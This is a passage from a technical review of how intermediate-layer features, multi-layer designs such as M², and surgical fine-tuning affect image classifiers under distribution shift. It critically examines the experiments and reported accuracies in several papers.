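| 8 | 70.3% | 71.0% | 44.0% | 44.3% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the nonlinear probe of the last-layer features beat the linear probe by only 0.7 points and was almost 5 points below a linear classifier on stage 3. In the ViT, nonlinear probes of two earlier layers gained about 2 points on CIFAR-10-C, but the nonlinear probe of the last layer did slightly worse than the linear one. If the later layers had only encoded the class information in a moderately nonlinear form, the nonlinear probes should have recovered more of it.

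The later layers probably lose information about corrupted images. This is uncertain because each probe of the last layer had about 268,000 weights and was trained on only 5,000 images. A probe trained on more images, or one that rescaled features with very low variance, might have recovered more of it. Uselis and Oh also note that results for the last layer varied considerably between runs.

Losing information under noise differs from losing a class feature that was redundant in training. Uselis and Oh ran the nonlinear probes only on the corrupted images. A similar test on CelebA or Colored MNIST would be more informative about entanglement, because in those datasets a network can rely on a spurious attribute instead of class features.

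On CIFAR-100-C, stage 4 was better than stage 3, and even the averaged features beat stage 3 by 1.3 points with a linear classifier. These results don't fit a general rule that the last blocks lose information. The finding that training on more classes shortens or weakens the tunnel could explain them, since the CIFAR-100 network has to keep more distinctions in its later layers.

### Collapse from layer to layer

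Uselis and Oh also measured how strongly the features collapse in each layer of ResNet-18. For two classes $i$ and $j$, they computed

$$V_{ij}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_i+\operatorname{Var}_j}{2\,\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2},$$

where $\operatorname{Var}_i$ is the average squared distance of the features of class $i$ from their mean $\mu_i$. A low value means compact classes with widely separated means. The average over all pairs of classes was lowest in the last layer, even for corrupted images. Other researchers had found that the layer with the most collapse depends on the new task. Uselis and Oh attribute the difference to the networks, because the earlier study used networks pretrained on ImageNet and tested them on other data sets.

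This result is compatible with the idea that collapse harms the last-layer features, but it does not explain why stage 3 works better. Compact, well-separated classes should be easier to classify, and by this measure the corrupted images were easiest to separate in the last layer. A linear classifier can also do well in a layer with a high $V_{ij}$, because most of the variation within a class may lie in directions that do not help to separate the classes, and the classifier can ignore them.

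### The sensitivity score

To explain the advantage of earlier layers, Uselis and Oh propose that their features change less under a shift. Their sensitivity score compares training images from a group $g$, such as blond men, with test images from the same group. The distance between two sets $A$ and $B$ is the average squared distance over all pairs of images,

$$\operatorname{dist}_l(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\|r_l(a)-r_l(b)\|^2,$$

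and the score of layer $l$ is

$$\operatorname{sens}_l=\left|\,1-\frac{\operatorname{dist}_l(\text{train}_g,\text{test}_g)}{\operatorname{dist}_l(\text{train}_g,\text{train}_g)}\,\right|.$$

Suppose a layer has a single feature, with values 0 and 2 for two training images. The four pairs, including each image with itself, have squared distances 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. If two test images have values 2 and 4, their squared distances to the training images are 4, 16, 0 and 4, which average 6. The score is $|1-6/2|=2$. It would be zero if the test images also had values 0 and 2.

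On CelebA and MultiCelebA, minority groups had much higher scores in the last layer than in earlier layers, while the difference was smaller for majority groups. Uselis and Oh conclude that intermediate layers are more invariant to the shift.

But in these data sets, the training and test images come from the same collection, so the score does not measure a change of domain. The images of blond men in the two sets differ only in whether the network has trained on them. A high score for this group therefore means that the network responds differently to the images it has trained on. This supports the idea that the last layers have memorized minority images, although LaBonte and colleagues' results suggest that memorization is not the main obstacle to refitting on CelebA.

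Collapse can also raise the score by itself. If the training images have variance $s^2$, the test images have variance $t^2$, and their means are $\delta$ apart, the score equals

$$\frac{|\,t^2-s^2+\delta^2\,|}{2s^2}.$$

The score is zero when $s^2=t^2=1$ and $\delta=0$. If training then reduces the variance of the training images to 0.1 while the test images stay where they are, the score rises to 4.5. The average position of the test images has not moved, and they may be as easy to classify as before. A high score in the last layer is therefore partly to be expected from neural collapse on training images.

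A layer can have a low score without separating class from domain. Suppose a layer stores only $y+d$, the sum of the animal and the ground, plus noise of the same size in training and testing. Every cat on snow has the value 0 plus noise, so training and test images of cats on snow have the same distribution and the score is about zero. But dogs on grass also have the value 0 plus noise, so the layer cannot distinguish them from cats on snow. Since every image in a group has the same class and spurious attribute, the score cannot show how the layer combines the two.

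Uselis and Oh also compared features one at a time, using 40-bin histograms of each feature's values with and without the shift, and averaged the differences over all features. For CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, this comparison does involve a real shift, from clean to corrupted images. The differences were similar across layers but generally smaller in the intermediate ones, and classifiers trained on layers with larger differences tended to be less accurate.

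For MultiCelebA, the histograms use only 40 images per group. If the values were spread evenly over 40 bins, two random samples of 40 from the same distribution would differ by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a large part of the measured difference could be chance. On any data set, averaging over features also ignores which ones matter for the class. A layer could have a low average because most of its features respond to neither the object nor the corruption.

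### Choosing a layer without out-of-distribution data

Uselis and Oh trained the zero-shot classifiers without OOD images but needed such images to find the best layer. They tried nine combinations of learning rate and penalty for each layer and selected the best result by OOD accuracy. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they used worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation images. Using OOD images for selection is common in this field, so the comparison with other methods is reasonable. However, a developer who has these group labels can use them for DFR and reach 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.6% on CelebA, compared with 87.1% and 82.0% for the zero-shot classifiers.

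Without OOD images, choosing the layer with the highest accuracy on new images from the training distribution (ID accuracy) would usually mean choosing the last one. In both the ResNet and the ViT trained on Colored MNIST, ID accuracy was highest in the last layer, although an earlier layer was best for OOD images. ID accuracy also generally rose with depth on the other data sets.

The best layer also varies between data sets, so a developer can't simply reuse the best layer from another one. Stage 3 was best for Colored MNIST and MultiCelebA, while the unpooled output of stage 4 was best for Waterbirds. Uselis and Oh also compared CIFAR-10-C with CIFAR-100-C one corruption at a time, using ResNet-18 for both, and the best layer often differed between the two. In the linear probe experiments, using stage 3 in every case would have gained 5.4 points on CIFAR-10-C but lost 1.3 points on CIFAR-100-C.

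Removing the average pooling is a safer rule, because layer 7 did better than layer 8 on every data set. The few-shot gains were only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.0 on CIFAR-100-C, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 7.3 points without OOD images for fitting. Removing the pooling requires no knowledge of the shift. However, it keeps the last convolutional blocks, so it cannot recover information lost in them.

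With several training domains, developers could also leave out each one in turn, train on the others and pick the layer that works best on the domain left out. Uselis and Oh did not test this, and they did not use PACS or a similar domain generalization benchmark. The method might fail if the unseen domain differs from the training domains in a new way. For example, a layer that works well for paintings after training on photographs and cartoons may work poorly for sketches.

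Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, object that work such as Uselis and Oh's assumes the type of shift is known in advance, which is rarely true for general-purpose models. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, use the same kind of test, training classifiers on CIFAR-10 and testing them on CIFAR-10-C. They also find gains in vision transformers from probing positions other than the last layer's output. They call these "oracle" gains because finding the best position requires knowing the test accuracy. Across 18 image data sets, probing one fixed position inside the last block recovered 42% of the possible gain on average. They identified this position from the same experiments, so it may do less well on new data. Neither study repeated the experiments on convolutional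 networks.

The same difficulty arises in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where the goal is to recognize unfamiliar images rather than classify them correctly. According to *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), how useful intermediate layers are depends on whether the new images differ in their classes or in their appearance. Its method combines evidence from many layers to avoid relying on any one. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) find that intermediate layers of pretrained models contain diverse signals of a shift, which detectors based only on the final layer cannot use.

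## Networks that combine features from many layers

A developer who does not know which layer suits a new domain can give the classifier features from many layers and let training weight them. Ballas and Diou propose this as the remedy for entanglement, and their networks do better on unseen domains than those they trained with ERM. But their design also adds parameters, a form of dropout and an extra loss, any of which could raise accuracy without separating class features from domain features.

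### Hypercolumns and attention

The idea comes from work on locating objects, not from domain generalization. In *Hypercolumns for Object Segmentation and Fine-grained Localization*, Hariharan, Arbeláez and colleagues (2014) wanted to determine which pixels belonged to an object. Last-layer features are too coarse for this, while early-layer features locate a bar precisely but do not distinguish a horse's leg from a tree trunk. They enlarged the feature maps of several layers to a common size and described each pixel by its hypercolumn, the vector of values at that pixel's position in all of these maps. Within an existing system for detecting and outlining objects, hypercolumns raised the mean average precision from 49.7 to 52.8. A redesigned system with a larger network reached 60.0.

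Hariharan and colleagues consider the last layer a sensible choice for ordinary classification. They describe it as the layer most sensitive to an object's category and least affected by pose, lighting and position, which is nearly the opposite of the entanglement hypothesis. Their results support combining layers for tasks that need the details the last layer loses.

In *Multi-layer Representation Learning for Robust OOD Image Classification*, Ballas and Diou (2022) adapted hypercolumns to classify whole images with a ResNet-18. They max-pooled the enlarged feature maps, joined them into one vector and added a linear classifier. They tested the network on NICO, which contains images of 19 classes, each in nine or ten contexts, and held out three, five or seven contexts per class.

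| Contexts held out per class | ResNet-18 | With hypercolumns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.6% | 82.8% |
| 5 | 78.1% | 81.3% |
| 7 | 78.9% | 83.0% |

The paper's text gives the gain with seven contexts held out as about 2.4 points, but the figures differ by 4.1. Both networks did better with seven contexts held out than with five, although they had fewer contexts to learn from. The choice of test contexts probably matters more than their number.

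In a 2023 design, Ballas used attention to select among the features. The network is a ResNet-50, and the method takes its feature maps after the 3rd, 7th and 13th blocks, which are the ends of the first three stages. Within each of these layers, it computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three learned linear transformations of the channels and $d_k$ is their length. Each channel thus becomes a weighted average over all channels of its layer, with more weight on those that match it. The classifier receives the results together with the output of the last convolutional layer.

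Accuracy rose from 83.32% with ERM to 85.52% on PACS, from 76.82% to 78.05% on VLCS, from 67.27% to 69.58% on Office-Home, and from 46.25% to 49.93% on TerraIncognita. The published table swaps the headings of the Office-Home and TerraIncognita columns. It also lists ERM's Office-Home accuracy as 62.27%, but only 67.27% fits the printed average.

### Selecting features with labelled examples

Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022), in *Head2Toe*, kept the network frozen and chose individual features from all its layers. Their reasoning starts from fine-tuning, which usually changes the weights of a pretrained network very little. To a first approximation, the fine-tuned network's output is then

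$$F(x;w^*)\approx F(x;w)+\sum_i c_i(x)\,h_i(x),$$

where $h_i$ is the value of feature $i$, from any layer, and $c_i$ depends on the changes to the weights. If the $c_i$ vary little from image to image, a linear classifier on features from all layers can do what fine-tuning does. Head2Toe builds such a classifier in four steps:

1. Average-pool the feature maps of each layer, scale each layer's features to the same overall size and join them into one vector.
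2. Fit a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature towards zero together.
3. Score each feature by $s_i=\sqrt{\sum_j w_{ij}^2}$, where $w_{ij}$ is its weight for class $j$, and keep the highest-scoring ones, often a few thousand out of more than a million.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to the selected features.

Evci and colleagues tested the method on 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled training images each. With an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, a linear classifier on the last-layer features averaged 57.0%, fine-tuning the whole network 63.6% and Head2Toe 65.8%. Grouping their results by task shows where the gain comes from:

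| Tasks | Last-layer features | Head2Toe |
|---|---|---|
| Six sets of natural images (animals, flowers, textures, scenes and others) | 68.2% | 68.3% |
| House-number digits | 47.5% | 84.1% |
| Four sets of satellite and medical images | 80.6% | 81.6% |
| Eight tasks such as counting objects or judging distance and orientation | 38.1% | 53.7% |

Adding features from earlier layers helps a great deal on tasks that depend on position, number or orientation, but hardly at all on natural images. Classifying ImageNet images requires little of this detail, so these results fit the view that the last layers of an ImageNet network lose information. The results provide little evidence that the last layers make features worse for recognizing objects.

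Evci and colleagues attribute the pattern to distance from ImageNet. They measure closeness by how much the last-layer features outperform a network trained from scratch, and find a correlation of −0.75 between closeness and the gain from adding one intermediate layer. Part of this correlation is automatic, because poor last-layer accuracy lowers the closeness score and leaves more room for a gain.

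They also checked whether the improvement came simply from having more features. Adding the best intermediate layer for each task, chosen by test accuracy, improved on the last-layer features by 3.5% on average. Adding the last-layer features of a second ResNet-50, trained with a different random seed, came within 1% of that result. Most of the gain therefore doesn't require intermediate layers, though using a second network doubles the computation.

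Head2Toe needs labelled images from the new task, which aren't available in domain generalization. Features selected for one task usually lowered accuracy on another, so features selected on photographs and paintings might not work well for sketches.

### How M² works

M², for multi-scale and multi-layer, is Ballas and Diou's main design. It learns from the training domains alone. In ResNet-18, it takes the outputs of 13 convolutional layers, including all the late ones. An extraction block processes each output through two or three parallel pipelines:

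1. A 1-by-1 convolution combines the $c$ channels at each position into $c/r$ new ones. With the usual setting $r=4$, a layer with 128 channels is reduced to 32.
2. Spatial dropout sets whole channels to zero at random during training. Ordinary dropout removes single values, which neighbouring values in the same map largely duplicate.
3. Max pooling reduces each map to a small grid. The pipelines use 8-by-8, 4-by-4 and 2-by-2 grids for early layers, and 7-by-7 and 3-by-3 grids for late ones.
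4. A small fully connected network turns the grids into a vector.

The network joins the vectors from all pipelines, and a single linear layer computes the class scores from the result. In ResNet-50, the extraction blocks follow the last convolution of every residual block.

The pooling varies little in scale. Its windows move one position at a time, so a window of width $k$ reduces a map of width $n$ to width $n-k+1$. To turn a 56-by-56 map into grids of width 8, 4 and 2, the windows must be 49, 53 and 55 positions wide. Each window covers most of the map, so each value in the grids records little more than whether a pattern occurred somewhere. Early layers can separate a cat from the grass because the two occupy different positions, but this pooling discards most of the information about position. Any separation after pooling has to come from differences between channels.

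### The contrastive loss

M²-CL adds a loss that compares images within a training batch at every extraction block. Let $u_i^{(l)}$ be the processed features of image $i$ at layer $l$, scaled to length 1, so that the product $u_i^{(l)}\cdot u_j^{(l)}$ is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. For each class $c$, Ballas and Diou compute

$$p^{(l)}(c)=\frac{\displaystyle\sum_{i<j,\;y_i=y_j=c} e^{\,u_i^{(l)}\cdot u_j^{(l)}/\tau}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k<m} e^{\,u_k^{(l)}\cdot u_m^{(l)}/\tau}} .$$

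The numerator covers all pairs of images from class $c$ and the denominator all pairs in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. With the ordinary classification loss $\mathcal L_{CE}$, the full objective is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{CE}-\alpha\sum_{l}\sum_{c}\log p^{(l)}(c),$$

with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\tau=1$ by default. It rewards similar features for images of the same class and dissimilar features for images of different classes.

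Suppose a batch contains a cat on grass, a cat on snow, a dog on grass and a dog on snow, and that a layer stores one attribute, either the animal or the ground, as one of two opposite vectors. With $\tau=1$, the sum of $-\log p(c)$ over the two classes is 1.87 if the layer stores the animal and 5.87 if it stores the ground. If all four vectors are the same, the sum is 3.58. The loss therefore strongly favours storing the animal. In a batch with only cats on grass and dogs on snow, storing the ground would also give 1.87, so the loss cannot correct a perfect correlation between class and background.

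The loss also favours discarding domain information over storing it separately, because any part of the vector that records the ground makes cats on grass less similar to cats on snow. This conflicts with the definition of disentanglement that Ballas and Diou cite, which requires a place for each attribute. If the loss works as intended, it makes the features more invariant and pushes every tapped layer towards the compact classes seen in neural collapse.

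Ballas and Diou note that the loss needs large batches. A class with fewer than two images in a batch has no pairs, so $\log p(c)$ is undefined unless the software skips that class. With 65 equally common classes, as in an idealized Office-Home, and the batch size of 128 used here, this would affect about 41% of the classes in an average batch.

### Accuracy compared with ERM

Ballas and Diou started from ImageNet weights and averaged three runs for each method. For NICO, the number of contexts held out per class is in brackets.

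| Test | ResNet-18: ERM | M² | M²-CL | ResNet-50: ERM | M² | M²-CL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.53% | 82.83% | 83.54% | 83.33% | 84.26% | 85.97% |
| VLCS | 69.81% | 76.11% | 77.78% | 76.83% | 76.81% | 78.36% |
| Office-Home | 57.10% | 61.29% | 63.27% | 67.27% | 69.64% | 71.07% |
| NICO (3) | 83.77% | 86.02% | 87.93% | 87.02% | 88.78% | 89.30% |
| NICO (5) | 79.53% | 82.81% | 84.10% | 83.66% | 86.88% | 87.68% |
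| NICO (7) | 74.53% | 81.64% | 82.14% | 82.04% | 85.84% | 86.90% |

M²-CL beat ERM in every comparison, by 1.5 to 8 points. The gains were generally larger with ResNet-18, but weak ERM results exaggerate some of them. On VLCS, ERM with ResNet-18 scored 84.80% on images from Caltech, while seven of the nine other published methods in the comparison scored above 95%. If ERM had matched their median on that domain, its VLCS average would have been about 72.6%, and the gain from M² would have been 3.5 points instead of 6.3.

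The same problem appears with the photographs in PACS. ERM with ResNet-18 reached 88.91% on photographs, the lowest of all the methods, and this domain accounts for two thirds of M²-CL's gain over ERM on PACS. If ERM's result on photographs had been the median, its PACS average would have been 81.7%, and M²-CL's gain would have been 1.9 points. On Office-Home, D'Innocente and Caputo's ordinary ResNet-18 had reached 59.81%, which is 2.7 points above the ERM result in this comparison.

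M²-CL can also be compared on NICO with a hypercolumn network by the same researchers that uses the same backbone. M²-CL scored 5.1 points higher with three contexts held out and 2.8 points higher with five, but 0.9 points lower with seven. In these three settings, M²-CL improved on the ordinary ResNet-18 in its paper by 4.2, 4.6 and 7.6 points, while the hypercolumn network improved on the one in its paper by 3.2, 3.2 and 4.1. M²-CL therefore appears to improve on simple hypercolumns, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the ordinary ResNet-18's scores differ between the two papers by more than 4 points with three and with seven contexts held out. Different held-out contexts or training settings may explain this difference.

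### What the parts of M² contribute

With ResNet-50, M² without the contrastive loss matched ERM on VLCS and beat it by about 1 point on PACS and 2.4 points on Office-Home. This is the fairest of these tests of combining layers because the ERM baseline is stronger than with ResNet-18. If entangled last-layer features were the main obstacle, access to every residual block should have helped on VLCS too.

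Ballas and Diou also varied the extraction blocks in ResNet-18. In the "parallel" variants, each pooling step has its own 1-by-1 convolution, while in the "cascading" variants all pooling steps share one. The following results are all without the contrastive loss.

| Pipelines | $r$ | PACS, no dropout | PACS, dropout | VLCS, no dropout | VLCS, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading | 2 | 78.83% | 80.26% | 72.94% | 72.84% |
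| Cascading | 4 | 78.93% | 80.89% | 72.99% | 73.26% |
| Cascading | 6 | 79.90% | 80.46% | 72.55% | 73.51% |
| Parallel | 2 | 68.16% | 79.56% | 74.93% | 73.46% |
| Parallel | 4 | 79.92% | 82.83% | 72.89% | 76.11% |
| Parallel | 6 | 79.21% | 80.89% | 72.87% | 73.18% |

The paper reports an average of 66.50% on VLCS for the cascading variant with $r=4$ and dropout, but the accuracies in that row average 73.26%, the value shown here.

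Without spatial dropout, all six variants did worse on PACS than ERM's 80.53%. Combining features from many layers may have made overfitting easier. Dropout raised accuracy on PACS in every pair. Other work suggests that dropping channels helps by itself. Guo and colleagues report that PLACE, which drops random channels in an ordinary ResNet-18, reached 84.51% on PACS, higher than M²-CL, though the training recipes may differ. Ballas and Diou did not test an ordinary ResNet with the same dropout, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of dropout from that of combining layers.

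The chosen variant, parallel with $r=4$ and dropout, is also an outlier. On PACS it is almost 2 points ahead of the next best, and three of the five other variants with dropout scored below ERM. On Pascal VOC, one of the VLCS domains, it reached 75.89%, while ten of the other eleven variants scored between 65% and 68%, below ERM's 70.12%. It is hard to see why keeping a quarter of the channels instead of a sixth should add almost 9 points. Chance probably played a part. These accuracies were measured on the test domains, so using them to choose the best variant favours lucky results.

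The contrastive loss added 0.7 points on PACS with ResNet-18 and between 1.4 and 2 points in the other comparisons on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home. With ResNet-50, it accounts for the entire gain over ERM on VLCS and most of the gain on PACS. The temperature experiments suggest that the smallest of these gains could be noise. On PACS, accuracy was 85.30% at $\tau=0.8$, 83.54% at 1.0 and 84.75% at 1.2, and it varied by 3.5 points across all 14 settings. At $\tau=100$, the largest possible similarity term is only 2% larger than the smallest, so the loss has almost no effect and M²-CL should perform like M². Instead, it scored 82.04%, 0.8 points below M², and that gap is as large as the 0.7-point gain attributed to the loss.

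The weight $\alpha$ had a clearer effect. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on PACS to 80.52%, and raising it to 1 lowered accuracy to 67.26%. Pushing too hard for similar features within each class evidently interferes with learning to classify.

Extra parameters are another possible cause. The extraction blocks enlarge ResNet-18 by a greater proportion than ResNet-50, and M² without the loss improved ResNet-18 more in every comparison. This pattern would also appear if the smaller network had more room for improvement. However, more connections to early layers did not seem to help. With ResNet-50, Ballas's attention method used three intermediate layers and scored 85.52% on PACS, 78.05% on VLCS and 69.58% on Office-Home. M² without the loss used extraction blocks at all 16 residual blocks and scored 84.26%, 76.81% and 69.64%.

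The extraction blocks may also have improved the last-layer features. They give the early layers a short path to the loss, so training can change those layers differently than in an ordinary ResNet. One could test this by removing all the extraction blocks after training, refitting a classifier on the last-layer features, and comparing it with a classifier refitted on an ERM network's last-layer features using the same images. If the gain remained, it would come from how the network was trained rather than from using features from several layers at prediction time.

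### Saliency maps

Ballas and Diou use saliency maps as their visual evidence for disentanglement. A saliency map for a class score $s_c$ shows the size of the gradient $\partial s_c/\partial x$ at each pixel of the image $x$, which is how sensitive the score is to small changes in that pixel. On NICO, the ERM network's maps highlight sky, road and grass, while M²'s maps concentrate on the object.

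A map of the class score is better evidence about the whole classifier than about entanglement, because it does not show whether the features are separate. Suppose the features are $(y+d,\; y-d)$, where $y$ is the strength of the evidence for a cat and $d$ is the amount of grass. A classifier that weights both features equally computes $2y$, so the grass disappears from the map even though each feature mixes cat and grass. Grass can also appear in the map of a network with separate features, if the classifier gives weight to the grass.

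The architecture can also change the maps. In an ordinary ResNet, average pooling passes an equal share of the gradient to every position of the final feature maps, including the background, whereas max pooling passes it only to the position with the highest value in each window. M² adds many max-pooling steps with large windows, so its maps will probably concentrate on fewer places whether or not it has separated class from domain.

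When domains differ in style, the location of the dark pixels gives little evidence of which features a network uses. The dark pixels would fall on the lines of a sketch whether the network recognizes a horse by its outline or responds to pencil strokes. The maps also cover only a small selection of images, with no measurement over the whole test set. It would be more informative to measure the share of the gradient that falls inside hand-drawn outlines of the object, or the change in the class score when the background is replaced.

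### Reading the domain from the combined vector

A direct test would freeze a trained M² and an ERM network with the same backbone, then fit linear and nonlinear probes to predict the class and the domain from either M²'s combined vector or the ERM network's last-layer features. The probes would use images that neither network was trained on, with the classes equally common in every domain. The combined vector may be longer, so the comparison should use the same number of dimensions for both, as Uselis and Oh did with principal component analysis. The test would then erase the linear domain information and refit the class probe.

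| Domain from the combined vector | Class after linear erasure | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Readable by a linear probe | Still readable by a linear probe | The two are separate or only linearly mixed |
| Readable by a linear probe | No longer readable by a linear probe | Class information depends on the domain directions |
| Readable only by a nonlinear probe | Still readable by a linear probe | The vector keeps the domain in nonlinear form |
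| Not readable by either probe | Readable by a linear probe | M² has discarded the domain |

If the ERM network's last-layer features gave the same results as M²'s features, entanglement would not explain M²'s higher accuracy. Researchers would also need to repeat the class probe on images from an unseen domain, because features that separate photographs from paintings might still mix the class with the style of sketches.

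A vector that keeps domain information may also need a different classifier. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* that the usual linear classifier is the weak part because it has only one set of weights per class, while the images of a class may form several clusters, one for each domain. They instead model each class as a mixture of Gaussian distributions. With the features $(yd,\; d)$, which no linear classifier can separate by class, cats form clusters at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and dogs at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. A mixture with two components per class can classify all four clusters correctly. It helps on an unseen domain only if that domain's images fall near the correct clusters. M² ends in a linear layer, so it cannot classify such features this way.

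Long and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to use intermediate features. If $Z$ is a domain-invariant representation computed from intermediate features $Q$, they state that the lowest achievable loss on the target domain is higher with $Z$ than with $Q$ by at least

$$I_T(Q;Y\mid Z),$$

the information about the class that $Q$ contains and $Z$ lacks. As printed, the theorem's conditions allow the classifiers on $Q$ to be the same functions as those on $Z$, in which case the difference is zero however much information $Z$ has lost. The result also needs a classifier on $Q$ that is flexible enough to use the extra information. Even then, it concerns the best classifier for the target domain, which a developer without target images may not find.

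### Comparison with results up to 2026

Later papers use a stronger ERM baseline for ResNet-50 than Ballas and Diou did. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists ERM accuracies from DomainBed for each PACS domain, which allow a comparison with M²-CL:

| Method, ResNet-50 | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
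| ERM in the M² paper | 83.90% | 78.60% | 97.30% | 73.50% | 83.33% |
| ERM in DomainBed | 84.7% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| M²-CL | 87.25% | 81.84% | 98.50% | 76.30% | 85.97% |

M²-CL's advantage shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.5, and on sketches M²-CL is 3 points behind ERM. Sketches differ most in style from the other domains, so disentangling class from style should help most there. Ballas and Diou used DomainBed's software for all their baselines but took the settings from each method's paper. Differences in tuning probably explain much of the gap between the two ERM results.

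Ballas and Diou's later method, GGA (*Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization*, 2025), trains an ordinary ResNet-50 whose classifier uses only the last-layer features. It is based on the observation that if a network's features do not depend on the domain, the loss gradients for different domains should be the same on average. For 100 batches early in training, GGA tries 250 small random changes to the weights per batch. It accepts a change if the gradients of the training domains then agree more closely and the loss rises by less than 0.1. The rest of training is standard.

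| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM in DomainBed | 85.5% | 77.5% | 66.5% |
| M²-CL | 85.97% | 78.36% | 71.07% |
| SAGM | 86.6% | 80.0% | 70.1% |
| GGA (2025) | 87.3% | 79.9% | 68.5% |
| MEDIC++ (2026) | 89.4% | 79.0% | 71.6% |

SAGM aligns the gradient of the ordinary loss with the gradient of the loss at slightly perturbed weights. Its figures here come from the GGA paper and are 1 to 3 points higher than those Ballas and Diou got when they ran it for comparison with M². The results for MEDIC++, a meta-learning method, come from *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026). That paper's ERM scores match the usual ones for ResNet-50, so it probably uses the same backbone.

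M²-CL is still close to the best of these results on Office-Home, where it leads DomainBed's ERM by 4.6 points and GGA by 2.6. GGA scores higher than M²-CL on PACS and VLCS without using features from earlier layers, though it uses domain labels, which M² does not need. Ballas and Diou left M²-CL out of their GGA comparison, which they restricted to ResNet-50 methods without additional components or ensembles. They now attribute failure on new domains to conflicting gradients during training, and suggest that an ordinary network can reach weights that generalize better.

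## How the best layer depends on the shift, the training data and the architecture

M² and GGA both change how a whole network trains. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested which part of a trained network to retrain when the images change. The best part to retrain was the first block for corrupted images and the final classifier for spurious correlations. It was not the last convolutional blocks in either case, which suggests that they are not always the problem.

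### Retraining one part at a time

Surgical fine-tuning means training one part of a network on a small labelled set from the new distribution while keeping all other weights frozen. Lee and colleagues used a ResNet-26 with three blocks for the CIFAR tests and a ResNet-50 with four for the others. They tested three kinds of shift:

- **Input-level shifts** are corruptions such as noise and blur, as in CIFAR-10-C and its ImageNet counterpart, ImageNet-C.
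- **Feature-level shifts** keep the classes but change what they contain. In Entity-30, for example, the class "vegetables" has different vegetables in training and testing. Living-17 does the same with animals.
- **Output-level shifts** change how features relate to labels. Waterbirds and CelebA belong here, along with CIFAR-Flip, which keeps the CIFAR-10 images but reverses the numbering of the classes, so that label 0 becomes label 9.

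| Data set | Labelled target images | Best part to retrain | Original network | Best part retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 1,000 | First block | 52.6% | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 5,000 | First block | 18.2% | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Living-17 | 850 | A middle block | 80.7% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Entity-30 | 1,500 | A middle block | 58.6% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
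| CIFAR-Flip | not stated | Final classifier | 0% | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| Waterbirds | 400 | Final classifier | 31.7% | 89.9% | 88.0% |
| CelebA | 400 | Final classifier | 27.8% | 86.2% | 82.2% |

The advantage over retraining the whole network is clear on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-Flip and CelebA, but on Living-17 it is only 0.4 points, within the reported errors.

The figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are probably worst-group accuracies, although Lee and colleagues describe all the figures here as averages. Their target sets for these two data sets have four groups of equal size. A classifier that used only the background would score 50% on such a set, and the original networks scored far less.

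A two-layer network shows why corruption can call for changing the first layer. Suppose the network computes $v\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(Bx)$, where $B$ contains the first layer's weights and $v$ contains the final classifier's. Suppose also that the shift replaces every image $x$ with $Ax$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. Replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ restores the original output for every image, because $BA^{-1}Ax=Bx$.

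Changing $v$ may not help at all. If the pixel values are centred on zero, a photographic negative corresponds to $A=-I$. When every entry of $Bx$ is positive, every entry of $B(-x)$ is negative, so ReLU sets all the features of the negative to zero. The last-layer features then contain no information about the class, even though changing only the first-layer weights would correct for the shift.

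In the opposite case, the images stay the same but every target value is multiplied by a constant $t$. Multiplying $v$ by $t$ solves the problem, while changing $B$ may not. If $t=-1$ and all the weights in $v$ are positive, no change to the first layer can make the output negative.

The best part of a network to retrain can be different from the part that is faulty. Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of one part of a ResNet-26 and then retrained each part in turn. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, while retraining the final classifier gave only 33.7%. When the noise was in the final classifier, retraining the third block worked as well (92.0%) as retraining the classifier (91.8%). A gain from retraining the last block could therefore mean either that its features were bad or that the new features made up for a bad classifier.

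### A new hospital, and images without labels

Camelyon17, a set of medical images from five hospitals, is closer to domain generalization than most of these tests. Lee and colleagues trained a vision transformer on images from some of the hospitals, then retrained parts of it on 100 labelled images from a new one. The model had been pretrained with CLIP, a method that learns from images and their captions. They ran the experiment with both SGD, which uses one learning rate for all weights, and AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight.

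| Part retrained | Accuracy with SGD | Accuracy with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 96.2% |
| Embedding layer, at the start | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 96.6% |
| Final classifier | 90.1% | 96.7% |
| Whole network | 92.3% | 96.4% |

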